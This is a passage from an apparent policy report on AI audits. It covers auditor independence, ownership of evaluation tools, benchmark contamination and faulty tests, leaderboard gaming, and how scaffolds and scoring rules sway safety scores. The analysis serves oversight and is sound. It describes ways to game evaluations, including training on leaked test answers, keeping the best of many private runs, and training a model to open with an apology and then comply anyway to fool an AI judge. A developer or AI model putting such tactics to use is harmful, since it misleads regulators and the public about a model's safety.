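Defendants got access to these tools because they might go to prison. The judges in *Pickett* relied on the right to a fair trial and on New Jersey's unusually generous rules for sharing evidence with the defence. The right has limits even for defendants. In *Chun*, the court held that the Alcotest's printed report wasn't testimony covered by the constitutional right to confront witnesses, and based its safeguards on due process instead.

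An AI developer that fails a required test might be able to make a similar due process argument if the state then fined it or blocked its product. A member of the public who thinks a model passed too easily has no comparable claim, and California's law on verification bodies, which lets them redact trade secrets from their reports, doesn't create one. Defence lawyers look for errors that make an innocent person seem guilty, and an AI developer would have the same motive to look for errors that make its model seem dangerous. Errors that make an unsafe model seem safe are more dangerous, but nobody in an audit has an equally strong reason to look for them unless a regulator pays someone to do it.

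The case for inspection applies mainly to an AI test's program and scoring rule. The questions have to stay secret because models could be trained on them if they were published, whereas publishing FST's code couldn't alter the DNA evidence.

Finally, these tools aren't a random sample. Lawyers fought over them because police used them widely and because public defenders or groups of defendants could pay for experts. Many defendants plead guilty without challenging the software, so worse tools may have escaped notice. Companies that willingly share their code may also never appear in a ruling. Legislators can learn from these cases what kinds of faults can go unnoticed in a secret tool, but not how many secret tools have them.

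## Experiments on auditor independence and the ownership of auditors' tools

Auditors report more truthfully when the company they audit neither chooses nor pays them and somebody rechecks their work. The best evidence is a randomised experiment on pollution auditors in India, and studies of car inspections and credit ratings mostly support the same conclusion. This research is about who hires the auditor, and nobody appears to have run an experiment on who owns the auditor's tools. The case against AI developers owning those tools therefore rests on weaker evidence, mainly a few recent deals and examples from other industries.

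### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many polluting factories to get an environmental audit every year. Each factory chooses and pays a private auditor, who measures its air and water pollution and reports to the state regulator. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a two-year experiment in which they and the regulator tried a different system.

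The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers put about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules. They randomly assigned each of these plants an auditor, who received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central fund. Plants under the old rules paid their auditors about 24,000 rupees on average. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors whose readings best matched the rechecks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

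Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in smoke, but rechecks found 59% of plants over it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, which is where someone inventing a number would probably put it. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings falsely showed that a plant complied. Auditors often charged less than it cost to collect the samples, so some probably never took any.

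The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported higher pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come simply from using more honest auditors. About six months after the last audit, plants under the new rules also polluted less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants had made most of the cuts.

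The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues argue that each part depends on the others. For example, rechecks do less good if a factory can still pick a lenient auditor, and random assignment does less good if the fee doesn't cover the work. The money in the central fund also came from the study, so the experiment didn't test whether a regulator could collect it from the factories.

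Auditors and recheckers used the same measuring technology and standard procedures, so the results don't show whether a factory-owned instrument would have made the reports worse. A standard method isn't enough to keep auditors honest, since nearly a third of the readings were false.

Ownership could still have mattered indirectly. The rechecks worked because a second team could take the same readings without the auditor's permission. If one AI audit firm owned a required test and refused to license it to a second team, the regulator couldn't recheck audits this way. Rechecking would be harder in AI anyway, because two competent teams could reasonably disagree about whether a model would help someone build a weapon, whereas laboratories should agree on how much sulphur dioxide is in a sample.

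### Car inspections in New York and Chile

New York State licenses private garages to test car emissions. Because the state fixes the price of a test, garages can't attract customers by charging less, but they can by passing cars that should fail. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages and other testing stations and found that failing a car made its owner 11% less likely to return the following year.

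Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised a station's pass rate by about 0.07 percentage points. Only 7% of cars failed, so stations passed roughly one more out of every 100 cars that should have failed. This was an observational study, and Bennett and colleagues did not directly observe cheating. But stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, and so had no customers to lose, didn't become more lenient when there were more stations nearby. New stations responded to competition about four times as strongly as established ones, which is a bad sign for AI auditing because nearly every firm is new.

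One part of the study is close to evidence about tools. A mechanic can hide a fault by erasing the codes stored in a car's computer, but this also clears several indicators, which return only after the car has been driven for a while. The test allowed two missing indicators on cars from 1996 to 2000 and only one on newer cars, so cheating was easier with the older ones. An additional competitor raised the pass rate by about 0.25 percentage points for the older cars and had almost no effect for the newer ones. The same stations had the same reasons to please customers in both cases, but the stricter test made it harder to do so by cheating.

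A well-designed AI test might similarly protect an auditor from pressure by leaving less to the auditor's discretion, but it wouldn't protect against a developer that controlled the test. The New York test reads diagnostic software that the carmaker supplies, so it is better at stopping a lenient mechanic than a dishonest manufacturer. In 2015, Volkswagen was caught selling diesel cars with software that made them clean their exhaust properly only during official tests.

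Competition did much more harm in Chile than in New York. Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026), in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, found that when a new competitor entered a local market, existing inspection firms' pass rates for older vehicles rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The effect was largest where one firm had held a monopoly. They think the effect in New York was small because most stations there already faced plenty of competition and were passing too many cars.

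Barahona and colleagues recommend giving each local market to a single inspection firm chosen by public tender. This complicates the usual argument against lock-in, because if AI developers can choose among competing tests, sellers have a reason to offer lenient ones, and more sellers could make the problem worse.

But the Chilean remedy doesn't justify letting a patent owner control a required test, because the government chooses the operator, the tender fixes the price, and a firm that cheats can lose its concession. Barahona and colleagues also suggest that the government could keep several firms in the market by assigning drivers to stations and charging them for switching. An AI regulator could likewise assign auditors, or choose the test itself, without giving one company a monopoly.

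### Who pays for credit ratings

Credit rating agencies used to charge the investors who read their ratings, and now mostly charge the companies whose bonds they rate. Moody's switched in 1970 and Standard & Poor's (S&P) in 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P switched. S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's when only Moody's charged the companies. After S&P switched, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. They rose only for bonds that created a greater conflict of interest, such as those likely to bring in higher fees.

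Higher ratings aren't necessarily less accurate, since a company that pays an agency may also give it private information that justifies a better rating. But this information would be unlikely to raise ratings only where the agency had more to gain.

The evidence on competition between credit rating agencies is mixed. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) found that as Fitch became a serious third competitor, the other two agencies' ratings rose and became worse at predicting default. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) found no link between Fitch's market share and inflated ratings after controlling for differences between industries.

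Having someone other than the assessed company pay may only replace one conflict of interest with another. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) offers preliminary evidence that credit rating agencies paid by investors favour ratings that suit those investors' holdings, although scrutiny from sophisticated investors reduces the bias.

These studies varied who paid the auditor, who chose the auditor or how many competitors there were, but none varied who owned the tool. They give good reason to expect that companies will use whatever influence they have over an audit, and owning the tool is one source of influence. However, they can't show how large the effect of ownership would be.

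### When a developer pays for the test or owns part of the tester

FrontierMath shows how a developer can gain influence without doing the testing itself. Epoch AI, a research organisation, released this set of very hard mathematics problems in November 2024. OpenAI had paid for the work and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch disclosed the funding only in December, when OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about OpenAI's role.

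OpenAI had agreed not to train its models on the problems, but the agreement was verbal, so outsiders had to trust both organisations. Epoch also withheld a set of problems from OpenAI, which was a much better safeguard. Because Epoch had kept control of the questions, it could run its own test of the public version of o3 in April 2025, and the model scored about 10%. The two tests used different versions of the model, different amounts of computing and a different selection of problems, so the result doesn't show that OpenAI cheated.

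An independent evaluator of AI models can become partly owned by a developer within months. In February 2025, Scale AI, which sells training data and model evaluations, announced that the U.S. AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, had chosen it as the first outside company to evaluate models for the institute. In June, the AI developer Meta agreed to pay about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang.

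There is no public evidence that Meta used its stake in Scale to influence a test. But news outlets soon reported that Google, one of Scale's largest customers, planned to stop working with the company. A developer legally required to pass Scale's test could not switch to another company as Google could, and would have to show an unreleased model to a competitor's partner. An AI law that approves a tool or a tester should therefore require a new review whenever its ownership changes.

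### When the owner also competes for audits

An audit firm that owns a required test can shut out its competitors without refusing them a licence. Suppose an audit costs any firm $100,000 in staff time. The owner charges competitors $50,000 to use its test and offers the whole audit for $130,000. A competitor would have to charge at least $150,000 to cover its costs, so the owner wins the work even if the competitor is better at it.

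The best evidence that owners behave this way is that brand-name drug manufacturers stalled generic competitors over shared safety systems. That evidence concerns competition and doesn't show that anyone got the safety checks wrong. In auditing, losing competitors could also affect the findings, because a regulator that doubts a result needs someone else to repeat the test. An auditor who notices a flaw in the test may also keep quiet if the test's owner can cancel the auditor's licence to use it.

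### Licences that forbid publication

For decades, software companies have restricted what customers can publish about their products. In 1983 David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, and two colleagues published a comparison of database programs in which Oracle's did poorly. Oracle then added a term to its licence that barred customers from publishing performance tests without its permission. Other companies copied it, and programmers still call such terms "DeWitt clauses".

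Courts don't always enforce license terms that restrict publishing test results. Network Associates, which made McAfee antivirus software, told customers that they couldn't publish reviews without its consent. New York's Attorney General sued, and in 2003 a state court ordered the company to stop using that language because it was deceptive. The court based its decision on how the company had worded the restriction, so the ruling didn't establish a general right to publish test results.

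A DeWitt clause in the licence for an AI test would let an auditor report that a model had passed the test, but not that the test had missed half the flaws planted in a trial. That would be worse than an ordinary restriction on software reviews, because people who rely on the audit would have no way to learn that the test was weak. A licence could also restrict what the auditor says about the model, particularly if the model's developer owned the test.

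Contracts have already kept the public from learning relevant facts about AI tests. Epoch said its contract barred it from revealing OpenAI's part in FrontierMath until around the time of the o3 announcement, and that it should have negotiated harder for transparency. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Kalkar and colleagues report that disagreements over publishing the findings already threaten the evaluators' independence.

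The simplest remedy is a law that stops software sellers from enforcing contract terms that limit what auditors can disclose in a required audit, with exceptions for test questions and dangerous technical details. An auditor shouldn't have to negotiate with the seller for permission to tell a regulator that the software doesn't work.

### When every auditor uses the same tool

Hiring a second auditor won't reveal a tool's mistakes if both auditors use that tool. Suppose a model has 1,000 flaws and each of two auditors misses 10% of them. If their mistakes are unrelated, about 10 flaws will get past both auditors, but if they make exactly the same mistakes, 100 will.

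Real tools fall somewhere in between. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, give a formula for the number of independent opinions that a group of auditors provides. If there are *n* auditors and the correlation between any two auditors' mistakes is *ρ*, the number is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

Ghanem and Al-Bander apply it to an earlier experiment in which nine AI models graded other models' answers. The nine models came from seven families, but their grades amounted to only about two independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. At that correlation, the two auditors in the example would both miss about 49 flaws, nearly five times as many as they would if their mistakes were unrelated. Ghanem and Al-Bander warn that grading answers isn't the same as auditing, so the figure is only a rough guide.

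Even tools written separately can fail in the same cases. In a software experiment that Ghanem and Al-Bander cite, programmers independently wrote 27 versions of a program to the same specification, and the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict, because some problems are hard for everyone. Kalkar and colleagues report a similar concern about people, because AI evaluators and developers' employees often know each other and tend to think about AI risks in similar ways.

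An owner can make this problem worse by preventing others from studying the tool or building an alternative. But a free tool has the same problem if everyone uses it. A regulator could keep one common test so that results are comparable, and also require each auditor to use a second method of its choice.

Auditors may not notice when a tool lowers the quality of their work. The UK's Financial Reporting Council, which regulates auditors, reviewed how the country's six largest audit firms used automated tools. According to Ghanem and Al-Bander, it found that none of the firms formally monitored how the tools affected audit quality, and only one had any indicators for measuring this. These large, well-funded firms therefore had no systematic way of knowing whether the tools made their audits worse, and new AI auditors may well be less careful.

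### Open tools that a developer maintains

Defenders of proprietary tools can fairly reply that an AI developer may also control an open tool. In March 2026, OpenAI announced it was buying Promptfoo, a company whose open-source program tests AI applications for weaknesses such as jailbreaks. OpenAI said it expected to keep developing the open-source version. Anyone can read, run and change the code, but the company that employs its main programmers decides which tests to include by default, which bugs to fix first and how well the program works with competitors' models.

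A company can also close later versions of an open-source tool. In August 2023 HashiCorp changed the licence for Terraform, a widely used program for managing computing infrastructure, so that competitors could no longer build certain products on new releases. The older code stayed free, and within weeks other companies had used it to start a separate version, now called OpenTofu, under the Linux Foundation.

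OpenTofu shows why an open licence is still valuable. If Promptfoo's default tests became too easy on OpenAI's models, auditors could see the change and keep using an old version or start their own version. They couldn't do any of this with a closed program. But someone would have to pay for the new version, and two engineers at $200,000 a year each would be a serious expense for one small audit firm. Twenty firms could share the cost for $20,000 a year each.

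A law that relies on an open tool should therefore specify the version and give someone other than an AI developer the final say over changes to it. Otherwise, a developer could change a required test by releasing an update.

### Grading the auditor, the tool and the evidence

Ghanem and Al-Bander's protocol, published in September 2026, treats independence as a matter of degree. It is meant for audits of AI agents, which plan and act with little supervision, including audits in which another agent does some of the checking. The auditor receives separate grades from 0 to 3 for who controls the auditor, for the "substrate" (the models, software and hosting that the auditor shares with the system under audit), and for how hard the evidence would be to fake.

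| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor shares with the audited system | What the evidence consists of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review themselves | Same model family, software and hosting | The system's own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same company | Different model version, but some shared software or hosting | Logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | A separate firm that the audited company pays | Different model family, seller and software; at most a shared cloud | Signed records that nobody can secretly alter later |
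| 3 | A firm that a third party appoints and pays | No shared AI component, and a separate source of data | Records from protected hardware, which the provider can't fabricate |

The lowest of the three grades becomes the overall grade. If a regulator appoints an excellent auditor who relies on the audited company's own AI model and on the system's account of what it did, the audit gets a 0. If an Illinois developer hires and pays the auditor, the audit could get at most a 2, however good the auditor's tools were.

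If an auditor or the audited company won't disclose which models and software it uses, the protocol caps the grade for shared components at 1. Ghanem and Al-Bander tentatively suggest a minimum of 2 on all three scales for high-risk systems, so an auditor using a tool with undisclosed components would fall short. This would put pressure on sellers of secret tools to name the components, which they could do without publishing their code or test questions.

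Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate how well different arrangements would work. In their model, an outside firm that uses the same family of AI models as the system it audits would find and report only 8.9% of the hardest-to-catch type of fault. An internal team with different models and tamper-proof records would find and report 51.6%. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that the exact figures depend on values they chose, and they haven't tested the figures on real audits.

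Their calculations also show a problem with using the lowest grade as a pass mark. That internal team gets a 1 overall, so it fails the suggested minimum for high-risk systems, but in the model it does better than an audit with a 2 on every scale, which finds 45.8%. Anyone who uses the protocol should therefore look at all three grades, which Ghanem and Al-Bander would require auditors to publish.

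The protocol doesn't deal with ownership directly. It covers who deploys, pays, hosts and instructs the auditor, but not who can withdraw its tools or stop it from publishing. An auditor could get good grades while depending on a licence that the audited developer could cancel. Questions about both would be easy to add, since the auditor already has to disclose its contracts and payments.

### Paying for audits and methods from a common fund

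The main proposals for reforming AI audits are meant to weaken the developer's control over the auditor's income. Brundage and colleagues want disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between audit firms and AI companies, and standard contract terms that would prevent developers from shopping for a friendly auditor. They also want a nonprofit body to oversee auditors and have the power to revoke their accreditation, and they call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

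Kalkar and colleagues propose a more detailed plan for payment. The law would require AI companies to pay into a common fund, and a separate administrator would choose and pay the verification organisations. These would compete by submitting plans for their tests, and the administrator would compare prices only among the plans that were good enough. A company could object to its evaluator for a documented conflict of interest or lack of qualifications, but it couldn't pick a replacement. The administrator would pay evaluators for completing the work, whatever they found.

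The plan resembles the Gujarat system in several ways. It also sets aside money for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto. Unlike in Gujarat, the companies would pay, as American drug manufacturers have done since 1992 through fees that help fund the FDA's reviews. Kalkar and colleagues prefer a compulsory fee for good reason. Meta put $130 million into a trust for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, but the board still depends on Meta to add more.

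The cost would be small for the largest developers. Suppose ten of them each need a $1 million audit every year. Repeating a fifth of the work, as in Gujarat, would add $2 million, and the fund could spend another $3 million on developing a new test. The total would be $15 million, or $1.5 million per developer. That is 0.3% of $500 million in annual revenue, the level at which the Illinois audit duty begins. Smaller companies would need lower fees, and Kalkar and colleagues propose a sliding scale.

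A common fund wouldn't by itself solve the problem of tool ownership, because an evaluator chosen through the fund could still rent its test from the company it was evaluating. The grants for shared methods that Kalkar and colleagues propose would give evaluators an alternative, but access "on equal terms" could mean that every auditor pays the same high price. The grant contract should let auditors use the method and any patents on it for free. The administrator should also ask each bidder who owns its tools and what the licences forbid, and reject any bid that depends on the audited company's permission.

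## Measurements of AI evaluation tools, open and closed

AI models can learn a test's answers in training if its questions are public, but outsiders can't find mistakes in questions that are kept secret. There is strong evidence that models learn public answers. The evidence that secrecy hides mistakes is indirect, because nearly everything known about mistakes in AI tests comes from tests that outsiders could read. Scores also depend heavily on the software that runs a test and the rule that scores it, and there is less reason to keep those secret than to keep the questions secret.

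### Leaked answers and faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified

The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI released in August 2024 and stopped using in February 2026. Each problem is a real bug report or feature request from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model changes the code, and a program then runs tests that the model isn't given. The problems and their solutions were on the public internet, so a developer could easily train a model on them by accident.

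OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company tested whether models had seen the benchmark's problems in training. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every problem. For at least some problems, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem, and Claude quoted a programmer's comment word for word. OpenAI didn't report how many problems this affected or how much it raised the scores, but GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible from the description alone.

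OpenAI also found that many of the tests were wrong. It took the 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six engineers examine each one. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Over a third of the 138 had tests that required details the description never mentioned. One test looked for a function called "get_annotation", so a correct fix that used any other name failed. Other tests checked for features that nobody had asked for.

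Those 82 problems are 16% of the whole set, so a model that relied only on the descriptions could have scored about 84% at most. The best score at the time was 80.9%, by Claude Opus 4.5, so OpenAI was retiring a benchmark on which a competitor led. The evidence is still specific enough to be convincing, but a developer shouldn't be able to decide when a legally required test stops counting.

Openness did not prevent these mistakes. Three engineers had reviewed each problem before OpenAI released the set, and anyone could read it for the next 18 months. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* had earlier put the share of problems with errors at an estimated 5–10%, well below OpenAI's later figure. But Epoch AI could make its own estimate only because the problems were public.

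OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI, but withdrew the recommendation five months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers found 249. Some tests were too strict, and others could pass an incomplete fix.

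The best models passed 80.3% of the public tasks. Even if only 200 tasks were broken, just 73% of the total were sound, so these models must have passed at least 50 broken ones. They may have benefited from lenient tests, guessed the hidden requirements or remembered the answers, but the score doesn't show which.

Scale AI also keeps some SWE-Bench Pro tasks private. OpenAI audited only the public tasks, but the private ones probably have similar faults if Scale AI built them the same way. Such undetected faults are the main reason to worry about secret tests. At least 16% of the problems in one well-known benchmark and about 30% in another turned out to have faults, and there is no reason to think that tests outsiders can't read are any better.

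Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, criticizes OpenAI for publishing the results of its two audits without saying which tasks it had labelled as broken, so other people can't recalculate old scores without those tasks. AI companies also advertise scores on tests that only they can see. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported 73.1% on an internal benchmark called Expert-SWE and disclosed nothing about its contents. Ganhotra proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail", which would also cover internal benchmarks. A regulator could reasonably ask for an audit trail for any test it accepts.

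Public tests let outsiders repair mistakes as well as find them. In *What the Specification Did Not Say*, Ding (2026) wrote a program that searches coding benchmarks for tests that depend on unstated names. In one benchmark, 25 of 98 tasks had such a test. Parts of the code with this fault failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar parts without it. Ding released the program and corrected lists of tests.

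Removing the faulty tests barely changed the ranking of the models. That is reassuring for a customer who wants to know which model is best, but less so for a regulator, because a legal pass mark applies to the score rather than the ranking. A fault that lowers every model's score by ten points could cause a model to fail when it should have passed.

### What a gap between public and held-out scores can show

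The usual check for contamination is to compare a model's score on public questions with its score on held-out questions, which developers have never seen. Suppose a model gets 180 of 200 public questions right (90%) and 156 of 200 held-out ones (78%). The gap is 12 points. Its standard error is

√(0.90 × 0.10 / 200 + 0.78 × 0.22 / 200) ≈ 0.036,

or 3.6 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 7 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 5 to 19. Chance alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, but contamination isn't the only one left.

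The held-out questions may be harder. Their writers may have written them later, after seeing what models could already do, or covered different subjects. The evaluator may also have run the two sets with different software. Ganhotra cites a 2024 study in which models did 32–62.5% better on the programming questions most similar to their training data than on the least similar ones. Some of that difference may also have arisen because common kinds of question are easier.

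Mistakes in the held-out questions could produce the same gap. If correct answers to 10% of them are marked wrong, a model that answers 87% correctly will score about 78%. The true gap would then be about 3 points, and an auditor who blamed contamination would be blaming the developer for the test owner's mistakes. Outsiders couldn't tell which was the cause without seeing the questions.

An owner can rule out some of these explanations in advance by writing all 400 questions together and choosing at random which 200 to publish. If that is no longer possible, an auditor can run an older model that finished training before the public questions appeared. If the older model scores 70% on the public questions and 60% on the held-out ones, the held-out questions are probably harder, and contamination explains little of the new model's gap. Using 1,000 questions in each set would also narrow the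 interval to about 9 to 15 points.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Developers can also get a flattering score by taking a test many times in private and publishing the best result. Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking of AI models, allowed this. Its users vote for the better of two answers from anonymous models, and a statistical model turns the votes into scores.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that in the three months before Meta released Llama 4, Meta tested 27 versions privately, Google tested 10, and academic laboratories tested none. Developers didn't have to publish the scores of versions they dropped. Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. A developer that submitted both and kept the higher score would have gained four places without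 improving the model.

Many of these researchers worked at Cohere, an AI developer whose models compete on Arena. LMArena, the company behind the ranking, disputed much of their case in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It replied that the two scores were within each other's margin of error, which is true but doesn't answer the objection, since the advantage comes from picking the highest of several noisy scores. Its better argument is that the advantage is small. It estimated that a developer that tested 50 versions with 3,000 votes would gain about 11 points, and said the gain would disappear as new votes came in. On a ranking where four models fit into 17 points, an 11-point gain could still move a model up a place or two.

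The two sides also disagree about whether access was unequal. LMArena pointed out that it had published its policy on private testing in March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many versions as it had capacity for. This policy gives every developer the same rights, but it mostly helps companies with many versions to test. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data from the votes, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared 30%.

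LMArena promised to mark a score as provisional if the developer had tested more than ten versions at once. A legal test needs a stricter rule, because a regulator may decide based on the first result and never see the later votes. The developer should have to register every attempt before starting it and disclose all the scores.

### How much the software and the scoring rule matter

A model that writes code or uses tools runs inside a scaffold, a program that gives it instructions, passes its commands to the computer and determines when it stops. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-Bench Pro with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code, which Anthropic makes. That 9.5-point difference is larger than many improvements from one model to the next. Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, test environment and computing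 limits in February 2026, and scores on SWE-bench Verified rose significantly. Epoch gave the new setup a version number and retested the main models, which is good practice for any tool that a law relies on.

The choice of scaffold can also change which model ranks highest. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely different scaffolds agreed on the ranking of the same models, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.85 on one benchmark and 0.15 on another, although the lower figure is very uncertain and could be as high as 0.58.

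In a capability test, a weak scaffold is the more dangerous error because it can make a model look unable to carry out a cyberattack that it could manage with better software. An auditor who has to use one seller's closed scaffold can't improve it. Kalkar and colleagues want each finding to apply only to the version, components and conditions that the evaluator tested, which would at least stop a developer from citing the result as evidence about a more capable setup.

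Safety tests depend even more on the scoring rule. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) scored answers to the prompts from five safety benchmarks, using all five benchmarks' scoring methods on each set of answers. Each of the 13 models answered each prompt only once, so every method scored the same text. On the ForbiddenQuestions prompts, that benchmark's own method rated 97% of the answers unsafe, while the other four methods rated about 45%, 35%, 29% and 12% unsafe.

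All five benchmarks draw on AI companies' published usage policies, but they score answers differently. The ForbiddenQuestions method counts almost any answer as unsafe, while the strictest of the others requires specific harmful details. Changing the scoring method moved results more than changing the prompts did, though Khan and Hadfield-Menell call this finding only suggestive because they had just 13 models, all open. The safest and least safe models kept roughly the same rank under every scoring method, but one model in the middle that specialised in finance moved nine places.

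A law that required "no more than 20% unsafe answers" without specifying the scoring method would therefore mean very little. The owner of a secret method could pass or fail the same model by changing a definition that nobody else could read.

A test can depend on proprietary parts even when its prompts and rules are published. In the study, three of the five scoring methods used GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, to judge the answers. Running such a test requires OpenAI's permission, even when it assesses a competitor's model, and nobody could repeat it exactly once OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o-mini. An open model is a safer judge for a required test because the regulator can keep a copy.

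In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) measured how question format affected five models' safety scores, using 4,400 scored answers. Changing the same questions from multiple-choice to open-ended shifted scores on some benchmarks by 5 to 20 points. Part of the shift came from the scoring, because a program reads multiple-choice answers while an AI judges open-ended ones. Gringras also calculated that a simple search for refusal words would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five findings.

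A separate, much larger part of the study compared scaffolds, using more than 60,000 scored answers. One scaffold split each question into parts, which usually dropped the multiple-choice options. On a test of whether models flatter users by agreeing with them, it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Gringras could trace these changes to the missing options by inspecting the code, and released the code so that others could check the work. A customer of a closed service could not have traced the cause and would have seen only that one model had become less safe.

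### Inspect, AI Verify, AILuminate and a commercial service

Several organisations already offer evaluation tools that are open in some layers and closed in others.

The UK AI Security Institute released Inspect, its evaluation software, in 2024 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell it. The licence doesn't mention patents, so it leaves patent rights less certain than Apache 2.0 does. The user supplies the questions, a scaffold and a scoring rule, and Inspect runs the test and keeps a detailed log. Epoch AI uses it for SWE-bench Verified.

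Singapore's AI Verify toolkit and Project Moonshot are both open source under the Apache 2.0 license. AI Verify was designed for older kinds of AI, such as a program that scores loan applications, and combines technical tests of fairness and robustness with a checklist about how the company manages the system. Project Moonshot tests language models with public benchmarks and simulated attacks. A company can run either tool on its own computers, which lets it check itself cheaply but also lets it rerun the tests until it gets a result it likes.

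MLCommons published only part of AILuminate, its test of how chatbots respond to dangerous requests. It released the standard, which defines 12 categories of hazard and explains the grades, and a sample of 1,200 prompts. Version 1.0 had about 24,000 prompts, and MLCommons kept those for the official test secret. It also withheld the AI models that grade the answers. Keeping prompts secret is easy to defend, but results vary so much with the scoring method that withholding the grading models is more of a problem. Outsiders have to rely on MLCommons for evidence that they work.

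Arena, the company that runs Chatbot Arena, now also sells evaluations. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that Arena's paid service gives AI developers and other companies detailed analyses based on its users' votes, and that the service reached $100 million in annualised revenue within eight months. There is no evidence that payment affects the public ranking. But Arena now earns its money from companies it ranks, as credit rating agencies do, and those agencies' record is a good reason not to make such a service compulsory.

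| Tool | Software | Questions | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Open (MIT) | User supplies them | User chooses the rule |
| AI Verify | Open (Apache 2.0) | Company's own data and a checklist | Open |
| Project Moonshot | Open (Apache 2.0) | Mostly public, and users can add more | Open, and users can add more |
| AILuminate | Partly open | Public sample, secret official set | Public standard, secret grading models |
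| Arena's paid service | Arena runs it | Users' prompts | Users' votes, which Arena analyses |

*Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) groups Chatbot Arena with Scale AI's rankings as private evaluation, because their organisers hide at least part of the process. That label is too broad to be much use to a regulator, since it doesn't distinguish secret prompts such as AILuminate's, which protect the test, from secret analysis, which mainly protects the business that sells it.

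### Gaming and dangerous content

A good argument for keeping test questions secret is that it prevents developers from training a model on them, by accident or on purpose. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to protect their criteria from gaming, but they want procedures to be transparent and reproducible wherever feasible.

The other argument is about security. A test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen more dangerous needs an answer key, and a good one is close to a set of instructions. A test of hacking ability may contain working attacks on software that people still use. Publishing either would create some of the danger that the test is meant to measure. The questions in the Virology Capabilities Test, which cover practical problems in virus laboratories, have been kept private for this reason.

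Researchers can sometimes avoid the problem by asking models about related but harmless knowledge. The public WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) benchmark does this for biology, chemistry and hacking. However, a model might know the harmless facts and still be useless to a terrorist, or the reverse, so a proxy can't replace a direct test when the stakes are high.

Developers gain nothing by gaming a retired test, so its owner can publish the questions unless they reveal information that stays dangerous, such as a recipe for a pathogen. Any plan that depends on eventual publication will therefore work for most AI tests, but not for the most dangerous biological and cyber questions.

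Scoring rules are harder to classify. Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite research in which adding an apology to the start of an answer shifted AI judges' preferences by up to 98%. A developer that knew which judge a test used could train its model to apologise and then help anyway, which is a fair reason to hide the exact judge while the test is in use. But a judge that an apology can fool is unreliable, so there is also reason to let independent experts examine it. The owner could publish the written rule and the judge's error rates without naming the judge.

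### Publishing a hash first and the questions later

An owner can prove that it hasn't changed a secret test by publishing the test's hash, a short code that a standard program calculates from a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces a hash of 64 characters. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash.

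For an AI audit, the steps would be:

1. The owner finishes the questions, the answers and the scoring program, and adds a long random number to the file. Without the number, someone could guess at a short question and check the guess against the hash.
2. The owner publishes the hash in a dated public register.
3. The auditor runs the test and reports the result.
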